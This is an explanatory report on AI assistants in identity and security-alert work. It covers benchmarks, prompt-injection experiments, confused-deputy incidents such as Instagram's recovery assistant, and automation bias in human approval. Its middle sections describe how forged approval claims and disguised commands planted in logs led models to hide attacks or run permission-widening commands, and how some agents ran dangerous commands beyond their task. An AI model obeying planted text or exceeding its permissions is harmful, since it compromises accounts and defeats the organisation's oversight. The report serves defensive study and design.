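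The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. They then ran it without further changes on a second set of recorded logs, with 337 alerts and a wider range of attacks, including password cracking. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised 2 false alarms. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge had the same incomplete evidence and upheld the wrong verdict. A separate reviewer doesn't help much if it doesn't detect that a search was too narrow.

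Some errors may be unavoidable when an investigator has only logs. In three of AIDA's seven misses in the main test, the log lines differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number. An investigator would need other information to tell them apart, such as a record of approved maintenance.

### What other tests measure

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how consistent a model's verdicts are. They took 30 minutes of logs from a web server during an attack and 30 minutes from a quiet period. For each period, the model received a summary of the network logs and an alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour". It chose from prepared queries, ran a keyword search, summarised the results, and called the activity malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers ran each of four models 100 times on each period.

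| Model | Attack called malicious | Quiet period called benign | Quiet period called uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 85% | 14% |

When the models had only the alert and the summary, none called the attack malicious in any run, so the searches clearly helped. The models wrongly called the quiet period malicious in only 2 of 400 runs. But GPT-5-mini, which had a perfect score on the attack, never cleared the quiet period. If it did the same with other harmless alerts, an analyst would still have to read every one.

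All these runs cover just two cases. A model that recognises one attack 100 times might still miss a different attack every time. The attack in these runs was also fairly easy to recognise, because the logs contained 286 failed logins for one user and the model's instructions were to look for repeated login failures. By contrast, the intruder in Karita's account had no failed logins.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) is the test with data closest to an identity administrator's. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, simulated eight attacks in a fictional company's Azure tenant and collected 57 tables of logs, including Entra's interactive and non-interactive sign-ins. The model receives some facts about an attack and must search the tables to answer a question, not give a verdict on an alert. For example, it may have to find the account identifier of a user who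 appears in an earlier alert.

A correct answer earns 1 point. If the answer is wrong but contains a fact from the path to the right one, the model gets part of a point:

- 0.4 for the last step before the answer;
- 0.4² = 0.16 for the step before that, and so on.

On the 589 test questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. Because the scores include partial credit, the share of questions Claude answered correctly can't be higher than 60.6% and is probably lower.

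Scores have risen quickly. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported a best score of 56.2%, from GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. The same model scored only 37.5% at a low setting, according to SC Media, so a buyer needs to know the setting as well as the model. GPT-4.1, the model in the ALERT-BENCH study, scored 0.338, a little over half of Claude Opus 4.5's score. A newer model might well miss fewer attacks with the five simple methods, but Tsegai and colleagues tested those methods only on GPT-4.1, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

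Encouragingly for identity work, Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the eight attacks on one much like Karita's case, in which someone took over accounts and sent fraudulent emails. It averaged 0.825 on questions about that attack and 0.491 on those about its hardest, a longer intrusion that began with phishing. *DiagChain* (2026), another benchmark of AI investigators, notes that ExCyTIn scores also vary with the number of steps between the question and the answer.

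An AI investigator's accuracy depends partly on existing detection systems. When Wu and colleagues removed the tables of security alerts and left only the raw logs, the average score for GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alert tables, it rose to 0.459, partly because the questions came from those tables. An agent that performs well on accounts Entra has already flagged may do considerably worse at finding a thief Entra hasn't detected.

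*APTInvestBench* (2026) measures how much of a long intrusion an agent can document. Across eleven models, agents gathered enough evidence for an average of 44.3% of the attacker's actions that the logs could reveal, but the records they formally cited supported only 25.0%. So an agent might find the new phone in Karita's audit log but not cite it in its report, and Natasha would then have to repeat the search.

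### If one alert in a hundred is an attack

Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, a much larger share than most SOCs would see. AIDA's precision of 0.948 would therefore be lower in ordinary use, for the same reason as the invented assistant's precision fell when it had more harmless accounts to examine. To estimate how much lower, one first needs AIDA's false-positive rate, the share of harmless alerts that it escalates. It follows from the published figures:

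1. AIDA's recall was 0.969, so it caught 218 of the 225 attacks.
2. Its precision was 0.948, so it escalated 218 ÷ 0.948 ≈ 230 alerts.
3. That leaves 230 − 218 = 12 false positives among 1,022 harmless alerts.

False-positive rate = 12 ÷ 1,022 ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose a SOC gets 10,000 alerts and 1% of them, or 100, are attacks. If AIDA makes errors at the same rates, the result is:

Real escalations = 100 × 0.969 ≈ 97

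False escalations = 9,900 × 12 ÷ 1,022 ≈ 116

Share of escalations that are real = 97 ÷ (97 + 116) ≈ 0.455

A little under half of the escalations would be real attacks, compared with 95% in the test. If only one alert in a thousand were an attack, that share would be about 8%.

AIDA would still be very useful at 1%, because analysts would read 213 alerts instead of 10,000 and miss only three attacks. Direct-Prompt would have higher precision, flagging about 60 attacks with 10 false alarms, but it would miss 40 attacks, so a buyer who compared only precision would choose the wrong tool. The estimate of 10 false alarms is rough because it is based on a single one.

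The Judge also looks more valuable at this rate than it did in the main test on 300 alerts. In that test, the Strategist proposed escalating 43 harmless alerts, and the Judge removed 31 of them. Without those corrections, the 10,000 alerts would produce about 417 false alarms instead of 116, and fewer than one in five escalations would be correct.

These estimates are based on only 12 false positives, so the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.0%. If 1% of cases are real, the share of escalations that are real could then be anywhere from about 32% to 59%. The false positive rate would also depend on the kind of harmless activity in the logs. AIDA dealt well with email programs that reconnect, but a company whose staff travel constantly and use several VPNs would give it harder cases.

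The result matters even more if the agent can act on its verdict. If each of the 10,000 alerts concerned a different account and the agent suspended accounts instead of escalating alerts, it would lock out 116 legitimate users along with 97 intruders.

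## How can an assistant be misled or its permissions misused?

The model in ALERT-BENCH made mistakes even though the attacker did nothing to mislead it. In real use, an attacker may try to mislead an assistant, because the person under investigation writes part of what it reads in a log. Prompt injection means planting text there so that a language model treats it as an instruction. An attacker can also ask an assistant to do something he lacks permission to do, in the hope that the assistant has that permission.

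### Text that outsiders write

Sign-in and directory records combine data that Entra generates with text that others supply. Entra records the time, result and request ID of each sign-in, but the visitor's own software supplies the browser description, and the record of a failed attempt may keep whatever the visitor typed as a username. Entra also gives each application an identifier, while the developer chooses its name. Similarly, the thief in Karita's mailbox chose the name of the rule that hides her invoices.

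Ordinary log software stores and displays such text without acting on it. A language model receives the vendor's instructions, Natasha's question and the log entries as a single sequence of text. Vendors train models to act on the instructions and the question but only read the log entries, and they can put markers around the entries. Even so, the model still has to distinguish instructions from data, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

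The planted text can mislead the model without containing an instruction, for example by claiming that an administrator has already approved the sign-in from Singapore. If the model treats the claim as true, its summary will wrongly reassure Natasha about a stolen session.

### False approvals in a log

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often planted text misleads an assistant that can read logs but can't change anything. Each of the 48 tests used 120 artificial log entries from attacks, with text planted in one field that an attacker could control. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, classified each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. The planted text counted as successful if the model called the entry harmless, omitted or played down the attack in its summary, or advised doing nothing.

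Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, and text made to look encoded failed at every task. With no defences in place, false claims of authority got the model to classify 68% of the malicious entries as harmless. Text that imitated the log's formatting corrupted 96% of the summaries. In those summaries, the model rarely stated outright that nothing was wrong, and mostly left out the attack or played it down. A program that scanned the assistant's answers for wrong verdicts would therefore have missed nearly all of the corrupted summaries.

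The researchers report no test without planted text, which would show how often the model misses these attacks anyway. The results for encoded text are a rough substitute. Encoded text never succeeded, so the model evidently recognised the attacks when the planted text had no effect on it.

They then tried three defences. The first marked every field as untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the markings but, instead of the filter, restricted the model to a few fixed answers. The last column of the table averages three results, one for the most successful kind of planted text in each task.

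| Defence | Average success, all four kinds of text | Average success, best kind for each task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% |
| Fields marked as untrusted | 17.3% | 43% |
| Marked and filtered | 13.2% | 26% |
| Marked, with fixed answers | 11.8% | 30% |

The middle column understates how vulnerable the assistant was because it includes kinds of text that hardly ever worked. An attacker who had practised on a similar model would drop those, and even the better defences would then fail more than a quarter of the time. Fixed answers give limited protection because the model reads the planted text before it chooses an answer. Nobody tested the filter and the fixed answers together, an obvious combination for a vendor to try.

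Newer models may well resist better than GPT-4o-mini. But these attackers had only one attempt at each entry and couldn't adjust their text after seeing what the model did, whereas a patient intruder might.

### When the agent can run commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that could act on their own, unlike assistants that only write summaries for a person to act on. Shah, who works at Amazon but did the study independently, had eight models investigate faults in a cloud system. The logs and error reports contained 32 planted commands, some of which would have widened an account's permissions. Shah tested each model on each command five times, and the test software intercepted whatever the model tried to run.

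| Model | Ran the planted command when free to make repairs | Ran it when told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

(The other three models ran between 11.9% and 33.1% of the planted commands when free to make repairs.)

How well a command was disguised strongly affected whether GPT-4o ran it. The model rejected one crude command in all five trials, but ran another in all five when the surrounding text resembled a normal company repair procedure. An identity team's logs and tickets contain many such procedures.

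A model can notice the planted text and still run dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the text in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 31 trials. It ran none in 50 trials with harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs (18%) than on planted ones (16%), so it probably ran them because of a general readiness to make repairs.

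Shah also ran the texts through commercial prompt injection filters. Microsoft's filter for Azure caught one of the 32 and Google's caught none, although both caught the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log lines. ITPro lists protection against prompt injection among the features of Microsoft's preview for managing agent identities. An identity team should test any such feature on text planted in its own logs before relying on it, since a demonstration with isolated phrases could be badly misleading.

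The agents in the right-hand column of the table still had the tools to make changes and were only instructed not to use them. If Shah had removed those tools, Llama's figure would have been zero instead of 30%.

### A help-desk worker asks for an administrator's password

An attacker can sometimes misuse an assistant's authority just by asking, without planting anything. The assistant is then a confused deputy, a program induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who has less.

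Suppose Ravi works on the help desk at Woodgrove Bank. He can reset passwords for ordinary staff but not for administrators, because anyone with an administrator's credentials can control the tenant. He asks the AI assistant to reset the password of Helen, a senior administrator. Helen may be locked out, Ravi may be on the phone with someone impersonating her, or Ravi may be acting maliciously himself.

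If the assistant uses delegated permissions, it acts with Ravi's permissions, and the directory refuses the reset however convincing his story is. But if the assistant is an agent with its own identity, it may have permission to reset any password, perhaps because senior administrators use it too. The directory then checks the agent's permissions and resets Helen's password, unless a separate check on Ravi's authority prevents it.

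Delegated permissions offer less protection when Helen is the user. If she asks the assistant to summarize a log and it follows instructions planted in the text, it can use any of her permissions that the client program passes on. An agent identity that could only read logs could not change anything, no matter who was using it.

An organisation can apply both limits and add a third for the task:

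Permitted actions = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task requires

The symbol ∩ means that an action must appear in every set. If Ravi asks for a new password for Karita, the only action in all three sets might be resetting Karita's password.

| Situation | Delegated permissions | Agent identity | All three limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi requests Helen's reset | Refused | Allowed, unless something checks Ravi | Refused |
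| Helen's assistant obeys planted text | Can use her permissions, within the client's scopes | Can use the agent's permissions | Can do only what the current task allows |
| A thief using Ravi's session requests Karita's reset | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The last row stays the same throughout because all these limits depend on the directory identifying the requester correctly. A flaw in ServiceNow, the IT-request system, undermined that identification. According to AppOmni, the security company whose researcher found the flaw, an outsider who knew only an administrator's email address could pose as that administrator and have an AI agent create accounts with full privileges. This was possible because ServiceNow used the same secret across the whole platform and accepted an email address as proof of identity when linking accounts.

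eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* quotes the vendor's advisory, which says an outsider could do whatever the impersonated user "is entitled to perform". Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would therefore not have helped, since the outsider had become the wrong user. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, files the case under unnecessary privileges and lists no exploitation. An agent without the power to create administrators would have left the impostor with much less to gain.

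### A stranger who says he is locked out

Account recovery is harder still, because a locked-out employee can't sign in to let an assistant act with their permissions. The same is true of a new clerk waiting for a first credential. Whatever handles their requests has to use its own authority, and it can't rely on a sign-in to establish who they are.

In March 2026, Meta began letting an AI support assistant for Instagram help users reset their passwords. Within weeks, attackers were using it to take over accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link somebody else's account to a new email address, and the assistant then sends a password reset code to that address. The attackers took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

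SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* reports that up to 20,225 people were affected. The true number may be lower, since Meta's count could include owners who reset their own passwords. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, but its filing in Maine dates the incident to 17 April, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026).

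Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, says that the AI tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code that should have checked whether the email address in the request matched the one on the account. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* puts more of the blame on the assistant, citing a security blog's description of a textbook confused deputy. Both explanations point to the same remedy, a working email check in ordinary code. A model better at detecting suspicious requests might have turned away some of the attackers, but this simple check would have stopped every request with an address that didn't match the account's.

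The Decoder also says the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication. Meta's letter says they could enter only accounts without it. Meta has an interest in the milder version, but it is probably right on this point, because the hackers themselves said their method failed on accounts with a second factor, according to Krebs on Security.

In a workplace, therefore, no assistant should be able to replace both a password and a second factor in one request. Okta's server already lets AI agents reset sign-in factors. An organisation that also let the same agent change passwords would remove the protection that seems to have saved many Instagram users.

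Meta has promised to check addresses against existing account information before it relaunches the tool. That check wouldn't be enough at Woodgrove Bank, where the thief in the stolen-session case registered his own phone on Karita's account at 09:12. If Natasha ends his session but overlooks the phone, he can claim to be Karita and say he is locked out. The assistant will then send the recovery code to his phone, because its number is now on file. A fixed rule should exclude recently changed contact details from account recovery, and send the case to a person if no older details remain.

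The new clerk has no account history. Her manager can confirm her identity in person, but for remote staff, an organization may be tempted to let software judge a video of the applicant's face. The Decoder, again citing the security blog, reports that attackers beat Meta's automated identity check with AI-generated video. This account is second-hand, but it is a good reason not to let an assistant issue a first credential based on video alone.

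Impostors fool human support staff too, as a threat researcher points out in the Krebs on Security report. A tired help-desk worker might have accepted the new email address as readily as Meta's assistant did. But a human help desk makes this mistake one call at a time, while anyone who hears about a flaw in an automated process can exploit it. Instructions for exploiting the flaw in Meta's process were circulating on Telegram.

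### Limits outside the model

Microsoft announced controls for AI agents in October 2026 in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes the post's central principle, that controls on what an agent can access and do "must sit outside the model". The experiments and the Instagram case support this principle. A directory that blocks a request will block it every time, while a model resists planted text only with some probability.

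The simplest such control is to give the assistant read-only tools, so that planted text can't make it reset a password or assign a role. Planted text can still distort a summary, since the model that Pandey and Bhujang misled had no tools. And if a read-only assistant can also send messages or open web addresses, planted text might get it to pass on the salary files it reads.

Agents that must make changes can work with permissions that expire. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* explains that under Microsoft's version, Dynamic Permissions, an agent starts with no standing permissions and receives only those its task requires, never exceeding its user's. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* adds that the permissions can shrink or end with the task, and that higher-impact actions can require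 a person's verified approval. In Ravi's case, the agent might receive permission to reset Karita's password and lose that permission after one use.

The design combines the three limits in the formula above and seems sound. But the vendor's description of this new product doesn't cover how often planted text still succeeds or how often a permission runs out halfway through legitimate work. Much also depends on who defines the task. If a language model reads Ravi's request and decides which permissions it needs, a misleading request could produce the wrong ones. A fixed list, with one set of permissions for each type of request, would be less flexible but easier to check. Neither approach would help if the caller Ravi is trying to help is impersonating Karita.

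Microsoft also plans to adjust an agent's permissions as its risk changes. In the company's example, an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The system removes its permission to approve expenses but lets it keep reviewing them. According to The Indian Express, Microsoft says an organisation can contain the agent without locking out the employee because the agent has its own identity. Other AI agents do part of this supervision, according to the same report. If they read the same logs and documents, the same planted text might mislead them too, so firm limits still have to come from the directory.

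Permissions also build up over time. According to MeriTalk, a May 2026 guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners warns of "privilege creep" in AI agents and advises organisations to start with low-risk uses and avoid giving agents broad access. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) likewise says that no agent's privileges should exceed its role and purpose. An agent given permissions for one migration in March may still hold them in November, much as Leah kept her payroll access after moving to marketing. Like Leah's identity, the agent's needs an owner and an access review.

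Separating data from instructions is worth doing, but the markings in Pandey and Bhujang's test reduced the average attack success rate by only about a third. A stricter method is to keep the text away from the model. The query system Sieve comes close, because its model is given only examples of the log's formats and a program does the searching. Natasha would read the resulting rows herself. If she also wants a written summary, a program could pass the model only the fields that Entra writes, such as the time, result and session ID, and leave out the browser description.

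That would deprive her of some useful evidence, such as the change from Edge on Windows to Chrome on Linux in Karita's case. Pandey and Bhujang suggest a compromise, requiring the model to cite the fields that support any verdict that the activity is harmless. An ordinary program could then reject the verdict if it relied only on text the visitor had supplied.

Shah proposes placing a similar program between the agent and the system to control changes. It would let the agent read freely, require a person's approval for most changes, and block commands that alter access rights. The last rule would have to change for an identity agent, whose job is to alter access rights. The bank could instead allow some of these changes with approval, such as adding a clerk to the payroll group, and block others, such as assigning an administrative role.

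The approval has to come from a system the agent can't operate. If the agent asks in the chat whether to proceed, planted text might cause it to skip the question or treat an earlier "yes" as permission. The request should wait in a separate queue until a person with the right role signs in and approves it, and the approval should cover only that change.

A model misled by planted text could describe a change to the approver as "restoring Karita's access" when the request would make Karita a User Administrator. The approval queue should therefore show the account, role and duration directly from the request, with the model's explanation underneath. The approver can then see what the change would do, provided she reads those details.

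## Does human approval catch the assistant's mistakes?

Approval catches a mistake only if the approver has time to look, evidence that doesn't come from the assistant, enough knowledge to judge the change, and the authority to refuse it. Suppose Helen, the senior administrator at Woodgrove Bank, has an hour to review 60 requests, or one minute for each. One is headed "Restore Karita's access", but the change would make Karita a User Administrator. If the screen shows only the assistant's explanation, Helen has nothing to check it against. She also has to know what a User Administrator can do. And if her manager complains about every delay, she may approve the request despite her doubts.

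### Automation bias

People also tend to accept a machine's output even when they could check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. Natasha would make one if the assistant wrongly identified a stolen password as the cause and she therefore did nothing more than reset Karita's password. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system didn't flag, such as the new phone on Karita's account.

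Wrong AI suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion in 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of cases correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers rated 45.5% correctly, down from 82.3%.

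Other experts have done much better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated a measurement, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a threshold 67 times. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, though it seemed to make them worse. Because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, the experts must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice.

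*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it involved experts doing familiar work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the odds that cadets at the US Military Academy would follow wrong AI advice on easy cases were about 60% lower than for the general public. However, most of the radiologists went wrong, even though they were experts reading ordinary mammograms.

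### Wrong verdicts on phishing emails

Bono's phishing trial is the closest experiment to an administrator's work. Bono planted errors in the agent's verdicts to see whether analysts would notice them. Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious. The agent had judged these emails correctly, so Bono changed its verdicts and wrote explanations to match. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation the agent had written for a genuine one.

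| | Analysts who saw the agent's verdict | Analysts with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an attack that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Cleared a harmless email that the agent called harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Called a harmless email malicious when the agent did | 54% | 48% |

When the agent called an email harmless, analysts became less suspicious of it, whether or not the agent was right. If the agent called 100 emails harmless and five were attacks, the same share as in the trial, analysts who saw its verdict would miss about two of the attacks and raise 13 false alarms. Without the verdict, they would miss about one and raise 33.

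Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it clears because people add little by rereading them. That seems too strong, since analysts who saw a wrong all-clear still caught the attack 54% of the time, and nobody will catch it if the agent closes the case. Whether a team should pay people to read 20 cleared emails to find one attack depends on how much harm a missed attack could do. Preventing the theft of an administrator account may well justify the reading time.

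Bono also says that analysts didn't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, citing the lack of a statistically significant difference between 54% and 48%. But each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email, so the trial could easily have missed a true effect of 20 percentage points. In identity work, an approver who rubber-stamped such verdicts would lock out legitimate users when the agent was wrong.

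### Approving without reading

Managers were approving whole access reviews unread long before AI. NHIMG, an identity security trade site, attributes this to a lack of evidence, citing an analysis by the company Twine Security. If a reviewer can't see enough to deny access safely, approval is the easiest choice. Phil's manager, for instance, knows that removing him from the Fresh Skin group might stop his work tomorrow and bring a complaint, whereas probably nobody will ever ask her why she left him in it.

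The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. An access review creates the same problem when approving takes one click but denying requires a written reason.

Nobody appears to have measured how often reviewers approve access without reading the details. Zluri, a company that sells access-review software, surveyed 215 technology and security leaders and found that 41% of enterprises miss their review deadlines, according to NHIMG. That figure measures only lateness, and a manager can meet a deadline by approving everyone's access unread.

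The best figures come from AI coding agents that ask permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence that users miss mistakes. According to the software site Hyrax, Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands, and they stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A program that screened the same commands stopped 89%.

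These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic was using them to promote automatic screening. A programmer at her own computer may also take more risks than an administrator managing 3,000 colleagues' accounts. But the decline over a session is a reason not to send Helen 60 requests at once.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

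### What security staff say

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres (SOCs) at 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three people who test defences by attacking them. All of them had used language models. The researchers asked them to rate five risks of using these models, and over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, above invented statements.

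Participants most feared missing an attack. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Analysts used to spend their days on false alarms, and now they worry that a model will dismiss a real attack and nobody will check its decision.

A few people admitted that they don't always check the model's output. They and others blamed inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion, and wrong answers that are argued persuasively. They also said that analysts feel less responsible when they make a decision with an AI system. One manager said that people skip the review once because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody assigned to it.

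Most participants wanted a person to check the model's output before it takes effect. Other proposals included a second human reviewer, a second model to check the first, written policies and regular training. Using a second model differs from asking one model to review itself, which mostly made verdicts worse in ALERT-BENCH. A majority of participants also wanted models to lean towards false alarms. That would reduce missed attacks at first, but it would lengthen the queue, and participants named exhaustion as a cause of careless approval.

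They disagreed about explanations. Many wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources, but one engineer pointed out that a model can produce a convincing argument for a wrong conclusion. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. So a summary that links each sentence to a log entry should help Natasha more than a well-written paragraph.

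These interviews record opinions, and over-reliance may have seemed more important because it was on the researchers' list. Almost all the participants suggested letting the model look things up in the organisation's own data, but only one reported doing so. Some said that only experts can spot a model's errors, while others found the models most useful for junior staff, who are least able to check them.

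### Can people keep up?

Companies that sell automated controls say human approval can't catch the assistant's mistakes. In announcing its Autonomous Agents, SailPoint said that when AI agents call tools at machine speed, "human review of every action is impossible", according to Help Net Security. SailPoint's technology chief mentioned 10,000 calls a second. At 30 seconds per decision, a reviewer would need about 83 hours to check one second of that activity. Okta also argues against periodic access reviews because they leave gaps while permissions change, according to SC Media.

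Some security staff agree. The security chiefs whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed called automation essential because of the number of alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already uses a language model to help handle "impossible traveler" alerts, the kind that Karita's sign-ins in Leeds and Singapore would raise. Analysts were divided on automated action. One said delay is riskier than a wrong decision, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. Another considered automated action too dangerous.

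Microsoft has people decide on actions with serious consequences, such as the remedies its Identity Risk Management Agent proposes and high-impact actions in Perception. CISA and its foreign partners advise starting AI agents on low-risk uses, which also leaves riskier decisions to people, at least at first.

The two sides are partly talking about different actions. Suppose the bank's agents take 20,000 actions in a day. They read data in 19,900 of them, change ordinary group memberships in 97, and assign administrative roles in three. SailPoint is right that nobody can review all 20,000, but Helen can easily spend ten minutes on each of the three role assignments. The total volume is therefore no reason to let an agent assign those roles alone.

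The sorting has to be right, though. If one of the 97 groups makes its members eligible to become User Administrators, adding Sam to it should be sorted with the role assignments. A fixed rule can check this if it is based on what each group grants and not only on the group's name.

The best argument for letting an agent act before a human reviews the case is that some attacks move fast. The agent could end Karita's sessions immediately, and Natasha could review the case within the hour. If the agent is wrong, Karita loses a few minutes. This works less well for the nurse who needs patient records at night, so what an agent may do alone should depend on the person as well as the action.

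### Each action, a rule or a sample

An organisation can have people approve each action, approve a rule in advance, or review a sample of actions afterwards. They catch different mistakes.

| Method | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A wrong person, role or duration, before the change | Attacks that the agent dismissed; steps that are harmful only in combination |
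| Approving a rule in advance | Every change of a forbidden kind | A permitted change for the wrong person |
| Reviewing a sample afterwards | Errors that recur, including wrong dismissals | Most rare errors; any harm already done |

An organisation could require human approval for every change and still never see its agent's false negatives. If the agent wrongly decides that Karita's sign-in was harmless, it proposes no change, so Helen has nothing to approve.

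Rules set in advance avoid the fatigue of repeated requests, but people may not use them that way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day's errands. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action, a second saw only the actions that a model had picked out, and a third wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

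People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 54% in the group with the model and 40% in the group with rules. The difference between the model and rules groups wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, people approved it two-thirds of the time. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

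Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would be glad of. The participants also weren't administrators. But the experiment shows why a bank should explicitly forbid any action it never wants taken, for example by an agent that assigns administrative roles. It also shows that a good filter isn't enough, because people approved almost half of the seven unrequested actions even though the model had identified them all.

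A person can also approve a plan, which is more specific than a rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only about 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may want the work done differently. An onboarding agent's plan could list all of Sam's groups on one screen, giving his manager a better chance of noticing the six he doesn't need.

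Sampling is the only one of the three methods that can find wrong dismissals, as long as the sample includes them. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts in a month and ten of them were real attacks. A reviewer picks 50 of the 1,000 at random, so each attack has a 5% chance of being in the sample:

Chance of finding at least one attack = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the reviewer recognises only 54% of the attacks she looks at, as Bono's analysts did, the chance falls to about 24%. A larger sample would help, and so would taking more of it from privileged accounts, where a missed attack does the most damage. Sampling is better at finding repeated errors. For example, if the agent searches the wrong time window for every risky sign-in, even a small sample should soon reveal the mistake.

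### What the approver sees

A request that says only "Allow this action?" doesn't give people enough information to decide, and they make better decisions when they have better evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set at the start.

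In one case, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text then leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the approver knows where the file came from.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
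|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. The last screen stated the consequence in one place (for example, that the file contained raw invoice rows) and linked it to the log entries behind it. It did better than the plain log, but the difference could be due to chance. On violations that depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

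An identity agent could cause the same kind of trouble by making a group eligible for the User Administrator role and then, an hour later, asking to add Sam to that group. Helen would need to see both steps together. The volunteers had good reason to stay alert because half the requests they faced were unsafe. For Helen, it might be one in a thousand, and she would probably catch a smaller share of the unsafe requests than the volunteers did.

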